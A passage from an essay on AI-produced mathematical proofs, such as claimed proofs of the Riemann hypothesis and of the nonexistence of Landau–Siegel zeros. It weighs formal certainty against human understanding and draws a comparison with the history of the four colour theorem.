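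They are equally critical of intelligible arguments that don't establish their conclusions. They cite William Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces in the 1970s and 1980s, which contained major insights, but critics complained that its incomplete proofs held up other researchers.

In a later essay, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede add that a proof gives a reader reasons to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because the reader can in principle check the proof alone. The Riemann hypothesis proof only partly meets this condition. A reader can run the kernel on it without trusting Alpöge or Claude, but learns only that the steps are valid.

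Many mathematicians share this concern. An open letter from 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, puts conceptual understanding first. The Leiden Declaration, a set of guidelines on AI and mathematics that an interdisciplinary group produced in June 2026, treats certainty and understanding as twin purposes of proof. By that standard, a formal proof that nobody can follow fully provides certainty but does not yet provide understanding.

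Intelligibility depends on the reader and changes over time, which is a difficulty for De Toffoli and Duede. Geometers without a background in number theory could not have followed the unit distance proof, which specialists found quite readable. If a proof must be intelligible, OpenAI's Landau–Siegel manuscript may have become one only during October, as people worked through it, although its text stayed the same. It seems clearer to say that OpenAI proved the theorem on 1 October and that others explained the proof later. This does not affect De Toffoli and Duede's more important claim that mathematicians need the explanation as well.

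A second reply is that a correct proof helps mathematicians find a better one, because it shows which statement is true and supplies one set of tools that is enough to prove it. Number theorists had tried for decades to rule out Landau–Siegel zeros, but once they had a proof, they simplified it within weeks. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage agrees that understanding is the goal and tells students that mathematics is not a race to prove something "by button pressing". Yet in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) welcomes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and looks forward to mathematicians coming to understand it together.

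Models may still produce proofs faster than they can be explained. At least eight people worked on explaining or simplifying the Landau–Siegel proof, which was short and settled a famous question. OpenAI released 372 results at about the same time, and few will attract that much attention. Models can reduce the work of explaining, as they did for Banks, Green and Kerr, but in the process Banks describes, a person still verified every line.

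To spread the work more widely, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026, *oai-math-revised*) have set up a public collection where students, professors and enthusiasts can rewrite OpenAI's papers and fill in missing citations. They have also asked for volunteers to review the changes. Rewriting formal proofs can also help, but shortening a proof doesn't explain it. Anthropic's shortened version of the Riemann hypothesis proof is much easier to study than the original, but it is still code.

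Another obstacle is that mathematicians have traditionally earned more credit for proving an open conjecture than for explaining someone else's proof. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) describes proofs as a proxy for the real goal of human understanding, and notes that the proxy loses value when machines can produce proofs without that understanding. He proposes giving new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have received. According to Quanta Magazine, an informal competition is already emerging to find the shortest and simplest version of an AI proof.

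### The four colour theorem

Mathematicians had a similar argument half a century ago about the proof of the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border get different colours. In 1879, Alfred Kempe had published a proof that people could read, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake.

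In this method, you suppose that some maps need five colours and take one with as few countries as possible. Every map contains a country with at most five neighbours. If a country in this smallest map had three neighbours, you could shrink it to a point, colour the smaller map with four colours, and then restore the country in a colour that none of its neighbours has. So the smallest map can't contain such a country. Kempe found a further trick that handles four neighbours, but his argument for five failed.

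In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken replaced the case of five neighbours with a list of well over a thousand larger arrangements of countries. They showed that every map of this kind contains at least one arrangement on the list, and a computer checked that the smallest map needing five colours can't contain any of them. Many mathematicians were uneasy about a proof that nobody could check by hand, and some complained that it gave no insight into why four colours are enough.

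In the 1990s, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas found a simpler proof with 633 arrangements. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq in 2005. These later proofs made the theorem more certain and the method tidier, but they still needed a computer to check the cases. A correct proof was again useful to build on, but this time it did not lead to a three-page argument like Barreto's.

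The precedent supports both sides. Mathematicians accepted the theorem despite their unease, and the use of a computer did not stop them from looking for better proofs. But a theorem may not have a short explanation. The mutilated chessboard has one in the colouring argument, and the Landau–Siegel theorem turned out to have one too. Nobody knows yet how much of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is essential.

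Appel and Haken understood their strategy for proving the four colour theorem and used the computer for cases too numerous to do by hand. But a computer had finished checking the Riemann hypothesis proof while mathematicians were still trying to extract its strategy from the code.

### Explaining the theorem and explaining the search

Guo's limit on the weight of primes with the sign −1 clearly explains why Landau–Siegel zeros can't exist, but it doesn't explain how OpenAI's model found its proof. The determinant removed from the later versions may have been central to the model's search.

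OpenAI has sometimes offered both kinds of explanation. When it released ten proofs in the summer of 2026, it published Lean versions and a paper describing the solutions. According to Willison (2026), it also published a separate document in which a model "reconstructs how the proof came together" from unpublished reasoning traces. Readers can check the paper's mathematics without the traces, but they can't tell what the reconstruction left out or tidied up, so they have to take it largely on trust. Even an accurate reconstruction would have the same limits as the traces.

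Experts can also explain why people had missed a proof, which requires knowing the problem's history more than how the model works. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Tao says everyone who had worked on the problem began with roughly the same standard sequence of moves. The model instead used a formula that was well known in related areas of mathematics. Other mathematicians can see from this comparison which habit to question on similar problems, even if nobody ever learns what led the model to the formula.
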